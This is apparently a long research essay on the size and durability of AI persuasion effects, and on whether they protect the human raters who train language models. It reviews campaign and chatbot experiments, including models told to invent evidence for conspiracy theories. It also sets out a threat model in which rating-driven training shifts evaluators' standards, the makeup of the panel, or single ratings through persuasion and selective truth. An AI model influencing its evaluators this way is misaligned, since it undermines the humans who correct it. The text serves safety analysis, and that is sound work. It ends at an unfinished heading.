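# How large and lasting AI persuasion effects are, and how far they limit an AI's power to reshape its evaluators

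## The argument that human judgment is too hard to move

AI persuasion is a change in what people believe, want or do that an AI system causes by writing or talking to them. Researchers study it mostly through experiments in which they pay participants to discuss a political issue with a chatbot, then compare their opinions with those of people who didn't. Worry about elections, fraud and propaganda drove most of this work, but the results also matter for AI development. Developers train and correct large language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly with human judgments of what the models write. An AI that can persuade people can in principle persuade the people who judge it. One optimistic view holds that this danger is small because people are hard to persuade, and lasting changes are even harder to produce.

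Writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, limits it to giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation, which depends on deceit, as separate. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also counts deceit, shaping preferences, and capturing attention. The wider definition suits the evaluation of AI systems better, because a misleading answer that earns a high mark affects training as much as a sound answer with the same mark.

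### From a rating to a change in the AI

An evaluator is a person whose judgments developers use to train, test or correct an AI system. Commonly, the AI writes two answers to the same request and the evaluator marks the better one. Many thousands of these choices make up the feedback signal.

A training run produces far more answers than any workforce could read, so developers fit a second program, the reward model, to the evaluators' choices. It assigns each answer a score r, and a standard formula ties the scores to the choices:

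P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The gap between the two scores is about 0.41 if evaluators prefer A 60% of the time, and about 1.10 if they prefer it 75% of the time. The AI then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the AI's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers collect new judgments on these answers and repeat the process.

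Besides human ratings, developers steer AI models with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and with judgments from other AI models. Human ratings matter most where no automatic check exists, as with advice or explanations of contested questions.

The training process, or the AI it produces, optimizes for high scores. If a certain kind of answer happens to sway evaluators, it scores well and becomes more frequent, even without any intention to influence anyone.

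### Why the score and the quality separate

A rating is a measurable proxy for the quality that developers want. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, while writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government uses it to guide policy. This observation, generalized as Goodhart's law, also applies to ratings.

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an error, and that across ordinary answers the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A high score is then decent evidence of quality, but an answer that scores 10 points above average is expected to be only 5 points better than average, with error accounting for the other 5. Picking the top scorers therefore favors answers whose errors raised their scores, as well as better answers. Training makes this problem worse because it can create such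 errors. An evaluator with four minutes to judge a medical answer may reward a confident tone, since confidence often does accompany knowledge. Once the AI can produce that tone without the knowledge, the tone is no longer evidence of it.

The usual reply is that people keep correcting the proxy. Evaluators notice confident nonsense and mark it down, and developers refit the reward model, which closes the gap between proxy and quality until the next exploit appears. This fairly describes how developers work and explains why a flawed proxy need not lead to disaster. But it assumes that evaluators in the tenth round can recognise quality at least as well as those in the first.

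Optimization may undermine the use of fresh human judgments to correct an AI. The error in a score includes anything that makes an evaluator give a higher mark, including an argument that changes what the evaluator considers a good answer. Fresh judgments would then reflect the changed standard, and the next round of correction would pull the AI towards it. Nobody would see a warning in the data, because the evaluators and the reward model would agree.

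Office workers have already faced something close to this situation. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output during a problem-solving task. The harder they pushed back, the more intensely the model defended its answers. The consultants were checking work rather than producing training data, and a more forceful defence does not by itself show that they changed their judgments. But they were trying to correct the AI in the same conversation in which it was arguing with them, so Walsh advises companies to have staff check outputs outside the chat.

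### The optimist argument, step by step

The case for calm runs as follows.

1. Beliefs move little. One message or one conversation shifts the average person's view only slightly.
2. What moves fades. Much of the shift disappears over the following days or weeks.
3. Evaluators are many and replaceable, so one person's changed mind barely affects the feedback signal.
4. The anchor therefore holds. The standard by which people correct the AI stays roughly where it was, and Goodhart's law never gets far enough to do serious damage.

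These steps come from different writers, most of whom were writing about voters or the general public. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research agency CNRS, supplies the theory behind the claim that beliefs change little. Mercier (2020), in *Not Born Yesterday*, argues that attempts at mass persuasion almost always fail because people have what the book's summary calls "sophisticated cognitive mechanisms of open vigilance", which they use to weigh what they hear and who tells them. According to the abstract for his University of New England lecture, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*, his evidence ranges from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns. The campaign record needs separate examination, and all of this evidence concerns mass audiences rather than people who read an AI's answers for a living.

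The theory also has a weakness, because vigilance protects people from unreliable sources, and an AI may be reliable for a long time. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an invented scenario in which a politician ignores an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill. After the state spends $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician resolves to listen next time. A vigilant person should update on a source's track record in this way. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's book agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but finds his further claim, that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful, far less convincing.

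Simon accepts that AI systems persuade well in experiments. "Persuasiveness is actually the 'easy' part," he writes; the hard part is getting someone's attention and changing a view they already hold. His argument is about the public, and neither obstacle applies neatly to evaluators. Developers pay evaluators to attend to every answer, and an evaluator choosing between two summaries of a report she has just opened often has no settled view.

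For evaluators, laboratory figures on AI persuasion are more relevant than the modest effects seen in the world, because an evaluator is paid to sit at a screen and read what an AI has written, which is very nearly the situation of a volunteer in a persuasion experiment. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) names human control over AI as one of the things at stake, since an AI "could convince humans to act on its behalf", but concludes that persuasion in studies has not turned into persuasion in the world. Linch also gives more weight to the effects seen in the world than to the experiments, and places today's AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional persuader. Both may be right about elections, but their conclusions are less reassuring about evaluators.

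The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to making an argument about evaluators. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and they expect controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Together, these claims amount to a defence of human oversight, in which people stay in control because AI cannot talk them out of their own interests.

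*AI is not normal technology* argues that the prediction on persuasion is already on its way to being false, citing a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, beat humans in most one-to-one debates. That is weak evidence, because people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to refuting the prediction with a test that used real money, in which AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. Linch points out that the sums were fractions of a pound. So the part of the prediction about trained humans looks doubtful, while the part about serious self-interest remains largely open. The open part hardly matters for evaluators, because even someone who could never be persuaded against her own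 interests loses nothing by marking a persuasive answer generously.

Using many evaluators also doesn't remove errors they share. A large panel cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but every evaluator reads answers from the same AI, which can push all their marks in the same direction. Suppose individual marks scatter by 20 points and the AI's style raises all of them by 5. With 10,000 evaluators, the scatter in the average shrinks to 0.2 points (20 divided by the square root of 10,000), but the average is still about 5 points too high.

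### What an optimizer could alter

The word "anchor" covers at least three different things, and the optimist's premises protect them unequally.

The smallest change an AI can make to an evaluator's judgment is to the rating given now. An answer may win a good rating through charm, confidence or a mass of plausible detail, and the evaluator may reconsider within hours. The fading of persuasion gives no protection here, because the original rating stays in the data and the reward model trains on it. Only the premise that beliefs move little helps, and only to the extent that it is true.

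Most people who imagine an AI reshaping its judges picture it changing their lasting standards. An evaluator would come back the next week with a different idea of what a good answer looks like and apply it to everything, including answers from other systems. If the first two premises are both true, this kind of change is slow and difficult.

The makeup of an evaluation panel can change even if every evaluator's standards stay fixed. If 70 of 100 evaluators like agreeable answers and 30 like blunt ones, and 15 of those who like blunt answers get bored and leave, the share who like agreeable answers rises to 82%. A developer could produce the same result by dropping raters who often disagree with the majority, or by recruiting among a product's keenest users. Even Walsh's sensible suggestion that companies use separate AI "judge agents" for oversight changes who evaluates. The ability to replace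 evaluators, which the optimist argument counts as a safeguard, is one only if the AI's own outputs have not influenced how the replacements are selected.

### How researchers measure an effect

Whether beliefs move "little" depends on the unit and on the comparison. In most of these studies, participants rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, and researchers report the change in percentage points (pp). The raw change is not enough on its own, because people's answers also shift when they reconsider the claim or guess what the researchers hope to hear. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to the persuasive conversation or to a control group, which gets no persuasive message and often has a neutral chat instead. The effect is the difference between the two groups' changes. If agreement rises from 52 to 64 among those who talked to the persuasive AI and from 52 to 54 in the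 control group, the effect is 10 pp, not 12.

Simon gives about that figure for a study in which more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political topics with 19 language models. To compare it with results on other scales, researchers divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary within the group. With an SD of 25 points, a 10 pp effect is 0.4 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the control group to roughly its 66th percentile. With an SD of 40, it is only 0.25 SD. Raters who follow one set of guidelines tend to agree with each other more than the public does, so a shift of a few points that would be trivial among voters could be large relative to the differences within a trained panel.

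Published figures also use different baselines. Tadepalli reports that the AIs tested by Hackenburg and colleagues moved views about 5 points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did. This is the AIs' lead over human persuaders, not the total change in people's views. Simon's other figure, that a conversation was 41% to 52% more effective than a static message, is a ratio. If a conversation moved views by 10 pp, a static message would move them by about 7 pp. Only the difference from a control group tests the claim that beliefs move little.

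An average shift of 10 pp can also reflect very different patterns of change. Everyone may have moved by 10 points, or one person in five may have moved by 50 while the others did not move. In the first case, every rating on a panel shifts slightly. In the second, a minority of evaluators reverse their verdicts, and the outcome depends on how many comparisons were close enough for that minority to decide.

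## How little campaigns and advertising had moved people

Most of the evidence that people are hard to persuade comes from elections. Campaigns spend large sums trying to change votes, and researchers can test whether they succeed with randomized experiments on real voters.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits, television and online ads in American elections. For contact in the two months before a general election, the average effect on the vote was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fits the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. On that estimate, a campaign persuades about one in every 800 voters it contacts, or one in 175 at the upper end of the interval.

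Few of those experiments had measured face-to-face contact precisely, so the pair ran nine studies with Working America, a national organization that sends canvassers door to door. In the randomized studies, voters first joined an online survey on dozens of topics, so that they would not connect its questions with the visit. Canvassers then gave some of them a persuasive message and others a placebo conversation, and the researchers compared those in each group who had answered the door. In the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the pooled effect was −0.005 SD, or about a quarter of a percentage point in the opposite direction to the one intended, with a standard error of one point.

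The same organization did persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where its canvassers raised support for its candidate by about 11 pp, measured a week after the visits. All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so voters can't use party labels to choose between them. Ballot measures also carry no party label, and the average effect of campaign contact on them was 3.2 pp. The average for primaries was 4.5 pp, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. The near-zero figure therefore describes one kind of decision, a choice between two parties' candidates shortly before the vote.

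### How quickly the early gains disappeared

Campaigns do persuade people in general elections when the contact happens early and researchers measure support immediately afterward. Kalla and Broockman found four such studies that measured support again closer to the election. Three of them also tested the same kind of contact late in the campaign. The figures below are changes in support, in percentage points.

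| Contact | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailers, state legislative races | +3.0 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| Television ads, Texas governor | +5.4 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | +5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | +5.8 | +1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column differ reliably from zero. The later measurements are noisy, with standard errors between 1.4 and 3.4 points, and none of the four studies could rule out a remaining effect of two points. They are good evidence that most of the initial effect faded, but not that all of it did.

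The Texas experiment shows most clearly how fast the effect of ads fades. In January 2006, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues worked with Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign, as they describe in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* (2011). They randomized when ads began in 18 of the state's media markets and how much television time each market got, while pollsters interviewed about 1,000 voters a day without mentioning the ads. The research center J-PAL's summary, *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, reports a gain for Perry of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the ads ran and −0.17 points the following week. Radio ads had no significant effect.

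Gerber and colleagues interpret such a fast decline as a sign of priming, in which an ad brings favorable thoughts to mind while it runs but doesn't change the viewer's underlying assessment. *How Quickly We Forget*, which covers ads in the 2000 presidential race and the 2006 state and congressional races, also reports rapid decay. Some of the effect that fades may never have been persuasion. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* raises the possibility that people give the answers they think the researchers want immediately after a message, but feel no such pressure weeks later.

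Nearly all of this evidence measures the effect of one extra contact, and many tiny effects could add up over a campaign. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested an entire eight-month, $8.9 million program of social media ads against Donald Trump in 2020. The program made no difference on average to whether people voted, but this result leaves open whether the ads changed which candidate they chose.

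### Small effects on people who were watching

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, tested 49 real campaign ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. The control group watched a car insurance ad. Everyone answered questions straight afterwards, so the ads could not fail because people hadn't seen them or because their effects had worn off before they were measured.

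The ads moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.049 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Vote intention moved by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and inside and outside the closely fought states. This is the best piece of evidence for the optimist's first premise, because neither inattention nor forgetting can explain effects this small.

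A later correction slightly weakens the evidence that the ads' effects were uniform. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* lists eight numerical errors, none of which changes a conclusion. In one, the original article gave a p-value of 0.96 for a test of whether the effect on vote intention varied across ads and groups of voters, which would mean the results varied hardly more than chance predicts. The correct value is 0.0961, which misses the usual threshold for significance but leaves room for some real variation. The matching test for opinions of the candidates had already rejected uniformity, with a p-value of 0.0002.

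The spread matters because an optimizer would favor the strongest messages over the average one. Across the experiments, the effect on candidate favorability had a standard deviation of 0.07 scale points, larger than the average effect. If the spread is real, an ad one standard deviation above average would move opinion by about 0.12 points, or 3 on the 0 to 100 scale, which is still small but more than double the average.

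### Persuasion that lasted

Ads about famous politicians are a hard test of persuasion. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018), members of the public and of elite groups read one of five opinion pieces on policy. Their views moved about 0.5 points on a 7-point scale, or roughly 8 points out of 100, and the change lasted at least a month. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week.

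The best-known lasting effect comes from an experiment with doorstep conversations. Kalla and Broockman, who ran it, cite it as a counterexample to their own pessimistic findings. After Miami-Dade County banned discrimination against transgender people in December 2014, volunteers and staff from two LGBT organizations went to voters' homes. They talked with some voters about transgender people and with the others about recycling. As in the election studies, the voters had already joined what looked like an unrelated survey, and 501 of them came to the door.

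The conversation took about ten minutes. Canvassers asked voters to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked each voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider what that experience suggested about the lives of transgender people. These voters scored about 10 points above the control group on a scale of warmth towards transgender people. By comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference in acceptance persisted in surveys three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months after the conversation.

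Support for the anti-discrimination law rose too, but that evidence is weaker. No difference appeared until the six-week survey, when the researchers began defining "transgender" in the question. The treated group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. An attack ad lowered support in both groups but did not close the gap. By three months the ad's effect had disappeared, and the treated group was still 0.30 points more supportive. These last comparisons only just pass a lenient statistical test.

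Working America's canvassers also talked to voters face to face, so that can't be what set Miami apart. But they asked for the voter's main concern and then explained the candidates' records, whereas the Miami voters spent much of the conversation working through their own experience. By the autumn of 2016 voters had also heard months of argument about Trump and Clinton, while the Miami researchers suspected that many people did not know what "transgender" meant, so few can have had counterarguments ready. The Miami experiment tested the conversation as a whole, so it cannot show which part made the change last. An evaluator who questions an AI about an unfamiliar subject before rating the AI also takes part in a two-way exchange and lacks ready objections.

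### Would the same obstacles protect evaluators?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why campaigns persuade so few people. Evaluators get much less protection from them than voters do.

The oldest explanation for these small effects is that rival campaigns cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman reject the simple version, because an opposing campaign cannot aim its reply only at the voters researchers happened to pick. They accept a subtler version, that voters who have heard both sides already have every relevant consideration in mind, so another reminder adds nothing. Someone rating AI outputs usually hears no opposing side. If the two answers she compares share a misleading slant, neither corrects the other. If only one is slanted, she may prefer it because of the slant. Evaluators would hear both sides only if a developer arranged it, for instance by showing them a critique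 of each answer.

Scarce attention explains less of why these effects were small than people often assume. Canvassers spoke to voters in person, and in the corrected figures 91 to 96% of the people to whom Coppock and colleagues showed campaign ads reported having seen one, yet the effects were still small. Inattention probably shrinks them further in ordinary life. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that experiments overstate what campaigns achieve because they isolate a message from "the chaotic din of real-world politics". This is no reassurance about evaluators, because they must read the answers they rate.

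Strong prior views protect people from persuasion, most visibly through party loyalty. Most American voters now hold opinions that match their party's, so a fact about a candidate's position seldom gives them a reason to switch. The larger effects in ballot measures fit this account, but the advertising experiments fit it less well, since ads worked no better in primaries than in general elections. An evaluator judging an answer about abortion or immigration will have firm opinions, but one judging which of two explanations of a tax rule is clearer has no party to follow and is more like a voter facing an obscure ballot measure.

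The remaining reason is that people check claims against what they know. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, set this explanation against simple party loyalty, using four survey experiments with 113,742 people and 291 messages during the 2020 presidential race. Voters moved more when a message concerned a candidate they knew less about. Broockman and Kalla call the process "quasi-Bayesian", after the rule in probability theory for combining old information with new. In its simplest form,

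new view = old view + w × (message − old view), where w = m / (m + k)

Here k is the amount of information behind the old view and m is the amount the person credits to the message. Suppose a message supports a position 20 points above a voter's current view. A voter who already has nine messages' worth of information gives the message a weight of 1/10 and moves 2 points. A voter with one message's worth gives it a weight of 1/2 and moves 10 points. Both follow the same sensible rule, so the larger shift is not a sign of gullibility.

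A mailing in Oregon's 2008 Senate race fits the formula. It went only to voters who supported abortion rights, many of whom were unaware that the Republican senator did not consistently share their position. The mailing moved support by 3.9 percentage points, one of very few clear effects that Kalla and Broockman found close to a general election.

Of the four reasons, this one gives evaluators the most protection, but only where they know the subject. A doctor rating medical answers has a large k, while a generalist has a small one and only a few minutes to raise it. Voters, by contrast, spend months absorbing news from sources the campaign does not control. If AIs produce work that fewer people can check, more evaluators will be in the generalist's position.

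Campaigns also had little chance to learn from their failures, though they did better when they could. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's experiment found that a flyer about the governor's support for an unpopular law on transgender people's use of bathrooms seemed to win over Black voters and put off white ones. The organization had not predicted this, and removed many white voters from its list. According to a summary by the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), using experiments to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than the usual mix of polling, experience and intuition. Kalla and Broockman warn that such late gains may be flukes, and their own estimates of them rest on before-and-after comparisons without random assignment. A campaign can test and adjust in this way perhaps once or twice before election day, while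 training on human ratings does so continually.

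## How far one conversation with an AI moves a belief

Unlike a campaign flyer, which gives everyone the same message, a chatbot can answer a person's own reasons for holding a view one at a time, for as long as the person keeps typing. In the largest experiments that measure opinions immediately after such a conversation, the average shift is around 12 or 13 points out of 100. Coppock and colleagues, who also measured immediately, found about 1.2 points for campaign ads. Part of the gap comes from the topics, because most of the chatbot experiments asked about policies, or about claims that participants were already unsure of, rather than about famous politicians.

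### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists regard belief in conspiracy theories as unusually resistant to evidence, hypothesizing that it satisfies a psychological need. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected instead that earlier attempts to correct these beliefs had failed because the counterevidence was too weak or too generic. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), they had people talk with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. A control group had an unrelated conversation.

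After three rounds of dialogue, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20% of its starting level, so someone who began at 75 out of 100 would end at about 60. Belief fell even among people with deeply entrenched views, and so did belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation didn't cover.

New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes a later test on recent conspiracy theories, which lack the decades of published rebuttals that a model can draw on for old ones. Rand and other researchers studied 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some talked with a chatbot, some read a fact sheet of 15 sourced items, and others discussed cats and dogs with an AI. The researchers concluded that a chatbot can counter such theories while they are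 still emerging.

### The correction to the 2024 study

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the 2024 article. Journals issue these notices when they have found a problem with a paper and are still looking into it. Readers had trouble reproducing some of the article's numbers from the public files, and Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, gives two causes. The published analysis code used different rules for excluding participants from those the article described, and a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset.

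The three researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis, which they say matches the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, says that he and his students at Dartmouth College reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

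In September 2026 Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in the public archive Dryad. After screening, 748 people remain in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, and 2,044 of these 2,094 people rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The fall in belief is still described there as about 20%. The researchers have also prepared corrected figures and replacement supplementary materials, so a formal correction looks likely, but it is unclear whether *Science* has published one. The direction and rough size of the effect seem to hold, but the corrected files are the better source for exact numbers.

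### Talking people into them

Costello, Pennycook, Rand and six other researchers then tested whether the method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Their paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100 continued. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

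The researchers then told an AI to argue either for the theory or against it. In three of the experiments, they also allowed it to invent evidence. Participants could send up to ten messages but sent four or five on average, and a typical conversation lasted five to ten minutes. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| AI | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
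|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, the size of its effect on belief did not differ significantly between arguing for the theory and arguing against it. Removing the model's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

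These figures are changes from before the conversation to after it. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier experiments of this type had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something else. Their main comparison doesn't need to assume the same would hold here, because participants were randomly assigned which side to hear. The 25.7-point gap between the two groups in the first experiment is therefore a sound estimate of the effect of the AI's choice of side.

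The averages also don't show how often each kind of argument produced large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory mostly produced small shifts, which left many people thinking it might have some merit.

Correction worked well. After the conversation, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the AI had probably told them falsehoods, and a second AI then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to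 10% after the correction. But the correcting AI had the full transcript and the first AI's instructions, and an evaluator who has just read a misleading answer seldom gets that kind of help.

Participants also rated the AI, so they were evaluators of a sort. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for their theory rated the arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 among those who heard the case against. They also reported learning more, and both groups found the AI about equally unbiased. Yet 26.5% of the claims made in support of the theories were plainly false, compared with 11.8% of the claims made against them. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, participants rated the AI 0.23 SD higher when it argued against the theory. This evidence is too mixed to show that people rate a misleading AI higher, but it gives little reason to expect that evaluators will reliably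 rate one lower.

### What an instruction to tell the truth changes

In the third experiment, the researchers stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims for conspiracy theories that were plainly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. Its power to raise belief fell by roughly two-thirds, while its power to lower belief barely changed. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment separately, so they label its results exploratory.

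Refusal accounts for part of the drop. GPT-4o did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by roughly 8 points, 64% of its earlier effect.

A rise of that size from mostly accurate claims shows how much selective use of the truth can shift a belief. The model could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or place two true statements side by side to imply a false conclusion. Psychologists call this paltering. A fact-checker who reviews an answer claim by claim will find few errors, and an evaluator who checks a few of its facts will be reassured.

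The fourth experiment used four newer leading models and again permitted them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as the researchers asked, and between 41% and 89% of the claims they made in support of the theories were false. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of its conversations and argued against it in most of the others. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. So developers can build a model that resists such instructions.

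People's willingness to post publicly followed a different pattern. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to post it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in its favor fell by 23.9 pp. After hearing the case for it from Claude or Grok, that share rose by less than 9 pp, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful when they might spread something false under their own name. A private rating doesn't put a person's reputation at risk in this way, so the belief scores are probably the better guide to how an evaluator would respond.

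### Choosing between candidates

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion in elections, where campaigns had been least successful. During the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, they randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. According to one published summary, the conversations ran for three to five rounds.

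Participants' preferences between the candidates moved significantly, and by more than researchers typically find for video ads. The shift was smaller in the United States than in Canada and Poland. The weighting rule described earlier, in which new information counts for less the more a person already has, probably explains this. In 2024 Trump was running in his third general election in a row, so few Americans probably had much left to learn about him. Mark Carney, who led the Canadian Liberals in 2025, had never held elected office. But the comparison between countries was not randomized, so stronger party loyalty in the United States could also explain the gap.

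The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Such a warning should make people more guarded, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on surprise. The experiments are also a poor model of ordinary politics, because few voters would knowingly sit through a conversation with the other side's chatbot. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the AI spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". An instruction to be accurate therefore helps less when the model's knowledge is lopsided.

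### AI against human persuaders

None of these studies shows whether an AI persuades better than a skilled person when both use text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. It is a revised version of the paper that reported the charity donations.

In three of its four experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions, then talked by text with a partner who argued for it. They did not know whether the partner was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

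To find strong human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the policy positions, researched them for about eight paid hours, and earned more money the more they persuaded. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each group shifted people's views compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted them.

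| Human persuaders | Shift achieved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 pp. For the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions practicing against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They gained 1 pp, which was not statistically significant. The best individual estimate among all the human persuaders was 9.9 pp, 4 pp below the AI. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length.

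In the donation experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, a revised ratio of just over three to one. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023.

The comparison favored the AI in some ways. Human persuaders had to type every message during the conversation, without pasting in prepared text, and could not start a reply while their partner was writing. They also could not use their voice or face. These limits matter less for evaluators, who also interact with the AI through text.

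Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues fact-checked the claims in each conversation and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share that were inaccurate and participants' suspicion that the AI had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. Participants had no time set aside for checking claims, but many evaluators also have little time for it.

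### What a shift of 10 points means

How many people change sides depends on where they started on the scale, so an average shift of 10 pp does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Among participants in the British experiments who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Some people cross the midpoint between two ratings without any persuasion, so the AI's 16.5 pp lead over people on this measure is a safer figure than the 48%.

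Effects in standard deviations need the same care. Costello and colleagues report that the AI in their first experiment raised belief by 1.19 SD, a very large effect by the usual conventions. But the experiment included only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75, so participants' starting views were unusually close together. The 13.6-point shift implies an SD of about 11 points (13.6 divided by 1.19). In a population with an SD of 25 points, the same shift would be 0.54 SD.

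The weighting rule from the campaign studies can also be applied to this result. Belief in the experiment started at about 55, and the AI argued for 100. Participants moved 13.6 of the 45 available points, so the conversation had a weight of about 0.30. On this reading, they gave about five minutes of chat a little over 40% as much weight as everything they had known about the theory before. That might be reasonable for a subject someone has hardly thought about, if the information were honest. But following a reasonable rule doesn't protect people from an AI that is allowed to invent its evidence.

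These figures measure changes in what people believe, not in how they judge. Someone who now finds a conspiracy theory more plausible may still judge code or a report summary by the same standards. Researchers also told these AIs to persuade, so the figures show what a conversation can do but not how often an ordinary assistant does it.

### Could participants simply have been obliging?

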